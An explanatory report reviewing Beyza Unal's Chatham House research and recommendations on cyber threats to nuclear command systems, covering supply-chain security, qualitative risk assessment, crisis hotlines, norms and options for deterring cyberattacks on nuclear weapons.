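# Beyza Unal's policy recommendations on cyber risks to nuclear weapons

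## Unal's work and the danger she wants to reduce

Beyza Unal is a security researcher who has written on how cyberattacks could raise the risk of nuclear war and what governments should do about it. A "cyberattack" here means using digital means to disrupt, alter or damage another party's systems, while "cyber operation" is a broader term that also covers spying. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2020, when Unal was at Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Much of it has co-authors, so the recommendations associated with her are often joint ones. They all stem from the worry that in a crisis a government could act on a false warning, or on a false belief about its own weapons, because somebody had tampered with its computers.

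### Career and writings

Before joining Chatham House, Unal worked in the Strategic Analysis Branch of NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that leads the alliance's military modernisation. At Chatham House she was a research fellow, then a senior research fellow, and by November 2020 deputy director of the International Security Programme. She still held that post in December 2021, according to the Secure World Foundation's biography from that month, *Dr. Beyza Unal*. Chatham House now lists her as a former deputy director.

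Unal's first substantial text on the subject was a chapter written with Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist who was then Chatham House's research director for international security. It appeared in *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (2017), a volume by Borrie, Caughley and Wan from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) makes the argument most fully and draws on a meeting of nuclear, cyber and artificial intelligence specialists held the previous July. Two months after that paper, Unal published a short magazine article, *Cyber Armageddon* (2018), which she wrote alone. She was also the sole author of a 2019 paper on satellites, *Cybersecurity of NATO's Space-based Strategic Assets*. *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020),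 published in July 2020, covers the alliance's command networks.

She and Lewis discussed the findings of their 2018 paper at the UN in Geneva, and she later contributed expert input to the British government's UN submission on threats in space. On 10 November 2020 she answered questions from British members of parliament. The transcript, published as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), includes some of her plainest remarks on how little outsiders know.

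### What a nuclear command system does

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, carry orders to nuclear forces and prevent unauthorised use. The American system is the best documented, and Unal and Lewis describe it in some detail.

Warning of an attack begins with satellites and large fixed radars, which watch for missile launches and send their readings to a missile warning centre. The centre also draws on intelligence, weather and space-tracking centres. Before anyone treats a reading as an attack that may call for a nuclear response, at least two independent kinds of source, such as a radar and a satellite, must confirm it. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology. The reasoning is that two different kinds of sensor are unlikely to have the same fault at the same time.

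If both sources agree, senior leaders, the secretary of defense and US Strategic Command hold a missile threat conference. The president makes the final decision and has very little time. An order to fire then goes out as an emergency action message over several routes at once, some of which should survive an attack. Code locks on the weapons, known as Permissive Action Links, keep anyone without the right codes from using them. Submerged submarines can receive very long-wavelength radio signals but cannot reply. To answer, a crew has to surface or put up an antenna, which may give away its position. Even so, the US Navy requires a submarine to surface and validate a launch order that comes at an unexpected time.

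The two-sensor rule is a good defence against accidents but a weaker one against a deliberate attacker. Somebody who can reach both data streams, or the communications that carry them to the decision-makers, can make both streams show the same error. Unal and Lewis warn that leaders might then issue an order without enough information. They think even a partial intrusion would do some damage, because commanders who learned of it would lose confidence in the rule.

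In their chapter for Borrie and colleagues, Lewis and Unal listed thirteen areas vulnerable to attack. Four are the communication links between command centres, between allies' command centres, from command stations to launch platforms and missiles, and from missiles to controllers on the ground or in space. Five are data that crews need to aim and fire: targeting information for upload before launch, live targeting data from satellites, live targeting data from ground stations, weather readings, and the launch platform's position. The remaining four are the centres that analyse intelligence, the digital technology in transport, the laboratories and assembly plants, and any robotic or autonomous systems in the strategic infrastructure.

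The 2018 paper lists routes of attack without ranking them, on the ground that success through any of them could compromise the whole system. But a stolen staff rota is a much less serious problem than a forged launch order, and Lewis and Unal themselves say that data theft need not lead to danger, whereas tampering with industrial control systems (the computers that run physical equipment) could make machinery behave unsafely. They leave the ranking to a future study, which is a real gap for a defence ministry with a limited budget.

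### From an intrusion to nuclear use

Unal and Lewis argue that engineers designed the first nuclear weapons systems without considering hacking, at a time when computers could do little. Modernisation has since added digital parts to old equipment, and each one may give attackers a new way in. The traditional protection is the air gap, which keeps a computer physically separate from the internet, but Unal and Lewis consider it unreliable. Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, crossed an air gap on a thumb drive. In 2016 researchers at Ben-Gurion University extracted data from an isolated computer through the sound of its cooling fans, though this method would not by itself let anybody insert a false order. Submarines are hard to reach at sea, but technicians connect equipment to them in dock for testing and repairs. Attackers could also get in through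 suppliers.

An intrusion may also stay hidden. An attacker can plant malicious software in peacetime and set it to act only under a later condition, such as the arrival of a launch order. The victim may find it within days, after years, or never. So a government that has detected nothing cannot be sure its systems are clean, even if no one has attacked them.

Unal told the House of Commons Defence Committee that she worried more about spoofing, which feeds a system false information that appears to come from a legitimate source, than about jamming, which blocks a signal and is at least noticeable. "When you are spoofed, you don't even know that you are spoofed," she said. Her example was Russian interference with the satellite navigation of American ships in the Black Sea. The other witness, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cautioned that the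 facts of that episode are disputed and that the Russians can be boastful.

The last and least certain step is how leaders act in a crisis. In the simplest case, leaders with only minutes to decide believe a forged or corrupted warning of incoming missiles and fire. Unal and Lewis also describe a case in which one state secretly disables another's nuclear weapons. The attacker expects no retaliation and grows bolder, while the victim does not back down because it still believes in its deterrent. Both are overconfident and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

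A government that suspects its weapons or warnings may be unsound is worse off, and so are the allies who rely on its protection. Unal and Lewis say that such doubts would affect decisions in a crisis and weaken deterrence, but they do not explain in any detail how doubt alone would lead to a launch. In a passage of her magazine article that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2018) reproduces, Unal still argued that the mere suspicion of unreliable weapons should make governments reconsider how decision-makers react to cyber risks in a crisis.

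### What is known and what is inferred

False warnings reaching nuclear commanders are the best-documented part of this danger. Lewis and Unal, in their chapter for Borrie and colleagues, recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that signals of incoming American missiles were a false alarm because he "couldn't trust the computers". They also cite former US defense secretary William Perry's account of a training tape left by mistake in a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, which briefly led the US command to believe that 200 Soviet missiles were coming. Neither case involved an attacker, but the tape is a fair model of a successful spoof because it put a realistic picture of an attack into a computer that its operators trusted. The NORAD error was discovered in time.

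There is also good evidence that military networks have been easier to enter than their owners thought. In 1997 the US National Security Agency ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver and found that hackers could get into the military's telecommunications through commercial software. The armed forces then installed intrusion detectors, which picked up a real attack within months. This evidence concerns military telecommunications in general and does not show that anyone could forge a nuclear order.

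Other evidence in the 2018 paper is weaker. The paper cites press reports that hackers had got into a German-owned Patriot air defence battery in Turkey in 2015, and that the United States had sabotaged North Korean missile tests. Unal and Lewis rely on a newspaper opinion article by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, for the claim that internet connections exposed America's Minuteman missile silos. They cite no case of a cyberattack that put a false warning in front of a nuclear commander. Such a case might not become public, given the secrecy on all sides, but that isn't evidence that one has happened. The claim that an intruder could get into NC3, stay there unnoticed and bring about a launch is an inference from weaknesses seen elsewhere.

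The evidence is also lopsided, as Unal and Lewis acknowledge. Their account of command and control relies mainly on American sources because little is public about other countries. For instance, they rely on a retired Russian colonel's word that the Soviet back-up system Perimeter could not have fired without human involvement. Afina and colleagues had a similar difficulty with NATO. Most of their open sources date from the Cold War and some lack official verification, so they tried to fill the gaps through off-the-record conversations with officials and experts. When an MP asked Unal in 2020 to compare the risks to nuclear and conventional systems, she replied that the two increasingly share equipment such as early-warning sensors, that outsiders do not know how much they share, and that "we should be really careful not to overestimate what we know".

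### How likely she thinks it is

The title *Cyber Armageddon* on its own gives a misleading impression of Unal's position. In that article, Unal wrote that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities". The attacker would need physical or virtual access to closed networks, and could get it only by exploiting a range of weaknesses, perhaps with an insider's help. The 2018 paper rates the likelihood of *attempted* attacks, by states and other groups, as "relatively high and increasing". This is compatible with the article, since attempting an attack is much easier than succeeding. The 2017 chapter is harder to reconcile with it, because Lewis and Unal wrote there that, for satellites, the necessary technology was within reach of most states and of non-state actors. But the chapter also says that technical defences, air gaps and good training may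 be adequate to prevent any serious impact, and it treats theft of information as the likelier outcome.

None of these texts gives a numerical estimate of the danger. Unal and Lewis think the probabilities are too hard to quantify and prefer to assess threats, vulnerabilities and consequences together qualitatively.

By 2020 the tone was a little calmer still. Afina and colleagues wrote that "false confidence and false stress are equally problematic," and explained in the conclusion on the Chatham House website that civil society may be exaggerating the problem while officials at times understate it. They add that an infected USB stick does not necessarily compromise the system it is plugged into, because other barriers may stop the infection, and that experience of past incidents can even make a system more resilient. These points are sensible, but "equally" seems wrong given the paper's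 own examples, in which false confidence may lead to accidental nuclear use, and false stress to excessive fear, distorted policy and overspending. If those are the stakes, a government should much prefer false stress to false confidence.

### Artificial intelligence

AI is a small part of these texts and appears first as a hazard. Unal and Lewis feared that reliance on autonomous systems would produce automation bias, in which operators and downstream machines accept a system's output without checking it. They cited past near misses as evidence that human judgment should stay in nuclear decisions, and thought that rigorous monitoring by sceptical people and suitable algorithms could reduce the bias.

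Two years later Afina, Inverarity and Unal were more hopeful. Writing for Chatham House, they accepted that AI might at times challenge NC3, but they also suggested that simulation and the analysis of large data sets could give leaders valuable information when they have very little time, and that automated tools would increasingly find and repair weaknesses in critical systems. The second use looks safer, because an engineer can test a software repair before installing it. A leader with minutes to decide has almost no chance to question a machine's recommendation, and automation bias would do the most harm in that situation.

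Progress in AI is also relevant to Unal's 2018 premise that only a state could mount such an attack. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The model makes the expertise Unal assumed an attacker would need less scarce, but nobody had tested it on closed military networks, and an attacker would still have to get inside one.

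## Securing supply chains, procurement and the systems themselves

An attacker who wants to tamper with a closed military network first has to get something inside it. Suppliers routinely and legitimately bring in new parts, software updates and technicians with their own test equipment. Much of Unal's advice therefore concerns the supply chain, meaning the firms and processes involved in designing, making, delivering and maintaining a weapons system's hardware and software. Most of this advice is sound and fairly ordinary engineering practice. But parts of it conflict with each other, and auditors keep finding contractors who neglect even the basics.

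### How a supplier becomes a way in

Private companies do much of the work of developing and managing nuclear weapons in the United States and Britain. Unal and Lewis call this a "relatively ungoverned space". The phrase is a little strong, since they concede in a footnote that the United States considers supply chains when it manages risk. They could not tell how well it does so, or what measures other nuclear-armed states take.

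Unal and Lewis worry most about computer chips. Most countries buy chips on the global market instead of making them in national defence plants. Someone who tampers with a chip during design or production could make it leak data while it seems to work normally, corrupt the data it handles, or stop working. Unal and Lewis also conclude that North Korea's missile programme is open to infiltration through its suppliers, because debris from a rocket it tested in 2012 contained parts from Britain, the United States and South Korea. But foreign parts only give an attacker an opportunity. One of the imported parts that UN experts later listed, a camera filter against electromagnetic interference, is normally a passive component with no software to corrupt.

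Military contracts specify digital parts and software in advance, and these may be obsolete or compromised long before the equipment is retired. In 2017 the press reported that the control room of Britain's new aircraft carrier, HMS Queen Elizabeth, was using a version of Windows XP, which was already badly out of date. The Ministry of Defence replied that the systems were up to date and that the new carriers would not use Windows XP in operation.

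Firms also have good reasons to hide intrusions, which can hurt their share price and reputation and expose them to lawsuits, but governments can't judge risks that their suppliers hide from them. Unal and Lewis list known breaches at General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin in 2010 and 2011, but think little information about such breaches is public.

The best evidence on contractors comes from American inspectors, whose findings Afina and colleagues collected in 2020. In an audit of seven missile defence contractors, the Pentagon's inspector general found weak passwords, sensitive technical information on personal devices and poor oversight of outside service providers. Three had failed to find and fix weaknesses on classified networks. A second report, from December 2018, described a weakness that officials had known about since 1990 and never dealt with. These contractors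 and facilities handled missile defence data, so the reports do not show the state of nuclear command systems, but they show that security can be poor even where the work is classified.

### What Unal and Lewis want done

Their central remedy is security by design, which means setting security requirements from the first design stage instead of adding protection later. Designers would consider how each part might fail or let in an intruder before deciding how the system is laid out, manufactured and maintained. Afina and colleagues cite the US Army's Dragoon armoured vehicle as an example of the opposite. After the Army fitted it with more powerful weapons, testers found exploitable flaws, most of which predated the upgrade.

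Security by design comes too late for weapons already in service, so Afina and colleagues recommend regular scans and stress tests, with staff ready to develop and install repairs. Unal and Lewis similarly want engineering work to continue throughout a system's life. Office computers and industrial control systems age at different rates, so software may lose its manufacturer's support while the machine it controls still has decades of service left.

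They also want defence contractors to be responsible for telling governments about cyberattacks. A ministry that learns of an intrusion at one supplier can check that firm's past deliveries and warn others. However, the proposal sets no deadline or penalty, and it doesn't protect firms from lawsuits, which are one reason they stay silent about attacks.

Unal recommends that governments review important procurements for cybersecurity before buying, then use stress tests and simulations to judge whether a component gives reliable information. Stress tests are useful because a system that works well in normal conditions may behave differently in a crisis. They are much less likely to catch malicious code triggered by a particular event, unless the testers happen to reproduce it.

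Unal and Lewis want armed forces to stop relying on air gaps and to build several layers of security. Afina and colleagues observe that networks designed to be isolated rarely stay that way, because people patch them, maintain them and add digital parts. The recommendation is best read as advice to keep isolated systems off the internet but plan for somebody to cross the air gap. Unal and Lewis's suggestion that submarines may need a dedicated cybersecurity team on patrol fits this reading.

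### Assessing risk without probabilities

Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its consequence. Unal (2019) does not use this method in *Cybersecurity of NATO's Space-based Strategic Assets* because she considers estimates of the probability of a cyberattack "unreliable at best". She and Lewis prefer a qualitative method, in which assessors describe in words the threat (who might attack, and with what means), the vulnerability (the weakness an attacker could exploit) and the consequence. There is no risk without a weakness to exploit, and there may be little if nobody has a reason to exploit it.

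In a hypothetical case, assessors examine a replacement circuit board for the computer that processes signals in an early-warning radar. A few hostile states would have the motive and means to corrupt it, while a criminal gang would have little use for it, so the assessors rate the threat as high from those states and low from everyone else. If the chips come from the open market through an uninspected subcontractor, the vulnerability is also high.

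The consequence depends on how the board fails. A dead board is a nuisance, since the operators will notice and fit a spare. A board that shows missiles where there are none is far more dangerous, although the rule that a second kind of sensor must confirm an attack limits the harm. The assessors would probably call the overall risk severe. They would also know from their notes to inspect the subcontractor and make sure that the satellite data do not pass through the same model of board.

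The theft of a staff rota would rank much lower because its direct consequence would be modest. The method could therefore provide the ranking of dangers that Unal and Lewis left to a future study.

The method has two weaknesses. Unal and Lewis give no rule for combining the descriptions of threat, vulnerability and consequence, so two competent teams could disagree about whether a grave consequence with a small vulnerability is worse than a moderate consequence with a large one. The method also still relies on likelihood, because calling a threat "high" partly means that somebody will probably try. Even so, a made-up percentage would be worse. The method looks good for finding weak points but less good for dividing a budget among them.

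### Eighteen scenarios or seventy-two

Unal and Lewis also ask planners to work through scenarios with an aggressor and a defender. They write that, since nine states have nuclear weapons, there are "at a minimum, 18 scenarios". They seem to have counted each state once as aggressor and once as defender, which gives 18 roles, not 18 scenarios. Each scenario fills two roles, so nine scenarios could give every state one turn at both, with the first state attacking the second, the second attacking the third, and so on until the ninth attacks the first.

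If planners want every combination, there are 72 (9 × 8), because any of the nine states can attack any of the other eight. The order matters because a North Korean operation against American systems is a different problem from an American operation against North Korean ones.

Even the figure of 72 leaves out the terrorist and criminal groups that Unal and Lewis list among possible attackers, and it doesn't cover one of their examples, an improper launch in Pakistan, for which they name only one state. An attacker might also make its attack look like the work of a third nuclear-armed state. There are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways to choose an attacker, a victim and a wrongly blamed state.

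The miscount barely weakens the advice. Many of the 72 pairs, such as Britain and France, hardly need studying, and most repairs to a radar are the same whoever attacks it. By 2019 Unal herself was arguing that NATO could prepare its defences without detailed knowledge of an adversary's motives and capabilities. Scenarios are more useful for studying escalation, where it matters a great deal who the adversary is.

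### The proposals of 2019 and 2020

NATO owns some ground stations and terminals but no satellites, so it depends on its member states and commercial operators. In her 2019 paper, Unal recommended that NATO require contractors who work to commercial standards to follow minimum cybersecurity arrangements, and that it consider holding commercial contracts to military protection standards.

She also suggested finding out which companies the allies habitually use for satellite systems, so that they could check those suppliers first. Of all her procurement ideas, this one probably offers the most benefit for the least effort, because it requires little more than reading existing contracts, and a breach at a firm that supplies several allies could affect all of them.

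A year later, Afina and colleagues called for internal audits that extend to contractors and their subcontractors and cover weapons in service and in development. Montenegro, Romania, Bulgaria and Poland still had Soviet-era equipment, and NATO had said in 2018 that it was working to reduce its dependence on Russian-sourced equipment. In their conclusion, Afina and colleagues proposed a study of the cybersecurity of these Soviet-era systems. The study would be useful because some of the equipment may be too old to contain much that anyone could hack, in which case the supply of spare parts would be the bigger worry.

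They also accepted that NATO cannot defend everything, and asked where it can tolerate no risk and where it could accept more for less important assets. No system with computers in it can be free of risk, as they more or less admit, so in practice they are advising NATO where to spend first.

In December 2020 Unal and Afina (2020), in *How to Deter Cyberattacks on Nuclear Weapons Systems*, reduced the technical advice to five measures:

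- Identify the critical assets and map how they connect.
- Build diversity and redundancy into critical systems such as communications.
- Design systems that keep functioning under stress.
- Install reliable detection of interference.
- Audit frequently.

The mapping has to come first, since nobody can back up or audit a link they don't know about. Redundancy means having back-up components or routes so that one failure does not stop the system. A second identical radio, for example, helps if the first one breaks, but it shares any flaw in the design. Diversity means the back-up works in a different way, as when a command system has both a digital and an analogue route.

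### Where the advice pulls against itself

Unal and Lewis note that an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in common software can either tell the manufacturer, who then repairs it for everybody, or keep the flaw secret for use against an adversary. Secrecy leaves the agency's own side exposed if its forces or contractors run the same software. The secret can also get out. In 2017, the WannaCry attack used a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. Unal and Lewis do not say how to resolve this conflict. An obvious first step would be for governments to report any flaw in a product that their own nuclear command system uses, since they would otherwise be asking contractors to be more open than they are themselves.

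In 2019 Unal recommended standardisation as a way to deal with common weaknesses, with voluntary good practice as a fallback, but she also warned that it would leave the whole alliance open to the same remaining weaknesses. The risk depends largely on what the allies standardise. Requiring every contractor to verify its users' identities spreads few weaknesses, because firms can comply with different products, whereas having all allies buy the same device spreads every flaw in it.

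Back-up systems also have a drawback, because each one brings more parts, suppliers and maintenance staff to check. Afina and colleagues cite the security specialist Eric Grosse's view that "complexity is the enemy of security", but they conclude that approaches to resilience "should also be complex".

Sending nuclear orders by two routes protects well against lost messages, but it protects against forged ones only if the receiver compares the routes. Suppose that each route independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to deliver a genuine order and a 1 in 100 chance of carrying a forgery that would fool the crew. If the crew accepts an order from either route, the chance of losing a genuine one falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a convincing forgery rises to almost 2 in 100. If the crew requires both routes to agree, a successful forgery becomes very unlikely, but the chance of losing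 a genuine order rises to almost 2 in 100. Real attackers may strike both routes at once, so the actual risks could be higher.

A back-up may also need a political agreement. Unal noted in 2019 that Europe's Galileo satellites were technically compatible with the American GPS, but that no agreement yet existed for Galileo to take over if GPS failed.

### The 2020 compromise of the NNSA

In December 2020 it emerged that hackers had entered networks of the US Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Unal and Afina opened their explainer with this case. The hackers had hidden malicious code in routine updates to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and customers unknowingly installed it. In April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

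The Department of Energy said in December 2020 that its investigation had so far found the malicious software only on business networks, and that the department's essential national security functions, including the NNSA's, were unaffected. If so, the hackers did not reach the weapons or the systems that control them. This was an early statement by a department reporting on itself, but it suggests that keeping networks separate still has value.

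The case supports Unal and Lewis's warning about suppliers. It complicates the advice to keep software up to date, because customers let the intruders in by installing the updates promptly. It also strengthens the argument for disclosure. FireEye, a security company, discovered the operation after the hackers broke into its network, and other victims learned of it because FireEye published its findings.

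### Practice since then

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised security at the NNSA's Los Alamos laboratory as early as 2008. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) assessed the NNSA against six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for risk and monitoring it continuously. For ordinary computing, the NNSA had fully adopted four and its contractors three. For factory equipment and building controls, the NNSA had fully adopted none. It had taken up most of the practices for computers inside weapons or in contact with them, but had no strategy for the risks specific to those computers.

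The findings on subcontractors were the most worrying. The NNSA required its contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, yet three of the seven contractors did not believe this was part of their contract. This was rather good evidence for the "relatively ungoverned space" that Unal and Lewis had described four years earlier.

Edwards (2023) reported in *GAO Assesses NNSA's Efforts to Mitigate Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* that the work on weapons computers and factory equipment was still in its early stages in June 2023. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, which covers the same audit, adds that the NNSA was still trying to list the systems that might be vulnerable, the step that Unal and Afina had put first.

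By late 2025, GAO had marked all nine of its 2022 recommendations as implemented. The NNSA adopted a strategy for weapons computers in September 2023, and a year later it issued a directive that requires contractors to monitor all their subcontractors and makes that oversight part of their annual evaluations. These changes resemble what Unal and her co-authors had asked for, but GAO links them to its own recommendations, and the NNSA wrote the 2023 strategy in response to one of them.

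Recommendations listed as "implemented" also achieved less than that word suggests. For factory equipment, GAO had asked only that the NNSA work out what resources it needed, and the agency did so. GAO also recommended outside validation of contractors' security, but the directive, as GAO describes it, provides for monitoring programmes that officials approve, which is a weaker check. The new rules are a real improvement on paper, but it remains to be seen whether contractors follow them. Checking will be a large job because the NNSA relies on contractors to make or buy thousands of weapon parts, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025).

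The Defense Department operates the missiles, submarines and command networks. In November 2025 it began phasing in a certification scheme that makes a firm's cybersecurity status a condition of winning many contracts. Some firms may assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor. The scheme covers unclassified information on contractors' computers, so it should protect better against the theft of designs than against corrupted chips.

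Unal's influence is easiest to trace at Chatham House. Cournoyer (2025), in *Securing the space-based assets of NATO members from cyberattacks*, credits her with the paper's first draft and its central idea, which is to protect satellites in three tiers: mitigation reduces weaknesses now, adaptation prepares forces to operate after an attack, and resilience lets systems withstand and recover from one. Cournoyer proposes strict procurement standards and a directory of accredited suppliers. These measures have become more pressing because commercial firms now provide over 70 per cent of the satellite communications used for defence.

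Cournoyer reports the argument that many small satellites are safer than a few large ones because losing one matters less, but warns that a highly networked fleet may be just as vulnerable to cyberattack. Ground equipment needs back-ups too. On the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, hackers cut off tens of thousands of users of Viasat's KA-SAT network by attacking their modems, without touching the satellite.

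## Dialogue, crisis measures and norms between nuclear-armed states

Most of Unal's advice on crises and norms requires rivals to cooperate, so it is harder to carry out than supplier inspections, which a government can do alone. Norms are shared expectations about how states should behave, and they need not be legally binding. Unal and Lewis say little about them in their 2018 paper. They mention arms control once, as something states "can explore" along with other cooperative measures, and concentrate on ways to stop a crisis from escalating.

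### Measures for a crisis

Unal and Lewis's most concrete proposal is for cyber incident hotlines, direct links between governments for use when tension is high. If engineers find malicious code in an early-warning network during a standoff, their government may take it for the start of an attack. A call gives the rival a chance to deny responsibility or explain that the code was only there to spy. But the caller may not believe the answer, and has to admit a weakness to ask. Unal and Lewis themselves think nuclear-armed governments are unlikely to be open with each other about their cyber vulnerabilities. They make a possible exception for Britain and the United States, but those two countries have little need for a crisis hotline with each other.

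In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a direct line for cyber incidents and to notify each other of such incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 agreement. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) recommend more such centres, including between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states. One of their cases dates from 1995, when Russian operators misread the launch of a Norwegian research rocket. Russia's warning satellites worked properly and Norway had supplied details of the launch, but the operators did not have those details. A centre that passes routine notices to duty officers might have solved that problem, whereas a hotline between leaders would not have. In 2022 Russia and Norway still had no such centre.

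A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Unal and Lewis also want launch decisions to take more time and involve more people. Extra time would let leaders compare a warning with other evidence. But a land-based missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a government that intends to fire before the missiles land cannot add much time. It could gain time by preparing to absorb a strike and retaliate afterwards, which requires forces and communications that survive. Unal and Lewis want planners to study survivability country by country, but they do not explain where the extra time would come from.

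More decision-makers might spot a mistake, but they also take up time, and they help little if they all look at the same spoofed screen or defer to the most senior person in the room (conformity bias). To counter groupthink, Unal and colleagues recommend giving officers several chains of command to report through, so that no single superior can discard vital information. They also list whether to have more decision-makers, as a check, or fewer, for speed, among questions with "no definitive answers". This looks like a retreat from the 2018 advice, and it is probably justified.

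Sharing intelligence with allies could help test a suspicious warning, since an ally's radar or satellite may be out of the attacker's reach. Afina and colleagues ask how far NATO should trust the intelligence its members share, but do not answer the question.

Unal and Lewis cite with approval Russia's decision to cancel air force exercises and missile tests after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expect states to "err on the side" of such caution in uncertain times. Their concern has a precedent in the early 1980s, when Soviet leaders feared that NATO might use a large exercise as cover for a surprise attack. Historians dispute how close the Able Archer exercise of 1983 came to causing a war.

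However, this expectation has not held up well. Russia had little to lose by showing restraint in 2001, when it was not a party to the conflict. In February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin announced a high alert for Russia's nuclear forces. The United States acted more as Unal and Lewis had hoped, postponing and then cancelling a Minuteman missile test. One side can take such a step without an agreement, which makes it attractive when negotiations are stalled. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Khotcholava, 2026) examines how unilateral measures of this general kind can reduce nuclear risks.

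Unal and Lewis want leaders to take part in simulations with great uncertainty and little time. They insist that leaders attend in person, since a deputy's practice is of little use to the person who has to decide. Unal and colleagues made a similar case in 2022, when they also recommended training duty officers to notice their own biases. They compared leaders to a neurosurgeon who mentally rehearses operations that go wrong. The comparison is limited, because surgeons operate often and find out how their patients did, while no leader has that kind of experience with nuclear warnings. Still, simulations are cheap and need no rival's consent, so a government could start them immediately.

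### The survey of 2020

In their December 2020 explainer, Unal and Afina discussed how to deter cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems. They drew on a Chatham House survey of more than 80 experts, including serving and retired officials, academics, and people from international organisations and civil society. Most respondents saw a need for a code of conduct, a written set of voluntary commitments by states not to attack each other's nuclear assets. Some preferred hacking back, which means responding with a cyberattack on the party held responsible. A few went as far as suggesting a limited nuclear strike.

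It is hard to know how much weight to give the survey. The explainer has no percentages, so "most" could mean 51 per cent or 90, and it omits the wording of the questions and how Chatham House chose the respondents. A full analysis was promised for 2021 but does not seem to have appeared. Chatham House's *Nuclear Deterrence Discourse* (2020), which summarises an October 2020 workshop from the same project, does not mention the survey.

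Specialists surveyed in 2026 by APLN, a network of senior nuclear policy practitioners in the Asia-Pacific, ranked cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications as the greatest emerging threat. The ranking does not show which remedy they would choose.

### Three ways to deter an attack

Nuclear-armed states have a self-interested reason to agree to a code of conduct that keeps them out of each other's warning systems. A state that corrupts its rival's system raises the chance that the rival will fire on it by mistake. Unal and Afina consider diplomacy the least costly of the options and the least likely to cause escalation.

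Unal and Afina doubted that such norms would be easy to establish. Governments had barely begun to agree on how international law applies in cyberspace, and compliance would be hard to verify. For example, a state that found hostile code in its launch communications would have to convince others by showing forensic evidence and intelligence, which might reveal how the network is built and what its defenders can see. Unal and Afina warned that knowledge of the design alone could be enough for an attacker. The victim might well complain in private, or not at all.

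They also argue that rigid arms control has backfired. Their examples are the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. States left both treaties after complaints of non-compliance. This is a rather weak argument for voluntary instruments, because a state that cheats on a treaty can cheat even more easily on a declaration, and a treaty at least gives the other parties precise terms for judging compliance.

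Supporters of hacking back say that fear of retaliation may deter attackers. Without that threat, an intruder who gets caught may lose only its access. A cyber response also demonstrates capability without anyone firing a missile. Unal and Afina mention the American policy of "defending forward", which differs somewhat from hacking back because, as they describe it, it means acting pre-emptively on outside servers.

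Unal accepts that threatening to retaliate could deter cyber operations but thinks the risks far outweigh the benefits. Establishing who carried out an operation can take weeks or months. The US government took about four months to formally blame Russia for the SolarWinds operation. Even after the victim identifies the attacker, retaliating could prolong the crisis and end any chance of calming it. A response aimed at conventional military computers might also reach nuclear systems through unknown connections.

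International law also permits hack-backs only in narrow circumstances. The UN Charter would prohibit a hack-back that amounted to a use of force, except in self-defence. Below that threshold, the victim of an internationally wrongful act may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. These must be non-forcible, necessary, proportionate and as far as possible reversible, and the victim must first notify the responsible state and give it time to remedy the wrong.

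Unal and Afina call the notice requirement impracticable for hack-backs, presumably because a warned opponent would patch the vulnerability. They overstate this obstacle a little, since the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow urgent countermeasures without advance notice when the victim state needs them to preserve its rights. But the articles permit countermeasures only to make the offending state comply with its obligations, so a hack-back intended as punishment would still be unlawful.

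An asymmetrical response answers a cyberattack by other means, which could include a limited nuclear strike. The argument for such an extreme response is that a cyberattack that blinds a state's warning system could be preparation for a nuclear first strike, and a cyber reply might then be too slow and too weak. The threat of something much worse would give rivals a strong reason to leave these systems alone. Governments had already partly adopted this approach. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons, and Russia's 2020 deterrence policy had a similar provision.

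Unal and Afina agree that this posture could be a strong deterrent. But they object that it extends nuclear weapons into a non-nuclear field and that, if it failed, it could lead to an irreversible nuclear war. They also doubt that any nuclear strike can be truly limited. Chatham House's *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (2025) likewise calls talk of "limited" nuclear war misleading.

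Two further problems seem at least as serious. Misattributing an attack would be far worse here than in a hack-back, because a third party could provoke a nuclear strike on an innocent state. It is also hard to believe that a government would start a nuclear war over malicious code whose author it was still trying to identify. The 2020 workshop summary points out that deterrence depends on credibility and perception, and that there is no body of data on its successes and failures.

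Unal and Afina cite the International Court of Justice for the view that nuclear use might be lawful only in self-defence, when "the very survival of the State would be at stake". The Court's 1996 advisory opinion was less definite. It found nuclear use generally contrary to the law of armed conflict but could not decide whether it would be lawful in so extreme a case. The judges split seven to seven on these findings, which passed on the president's casting vote. An infected radar network would rarely threaten a state's survival.

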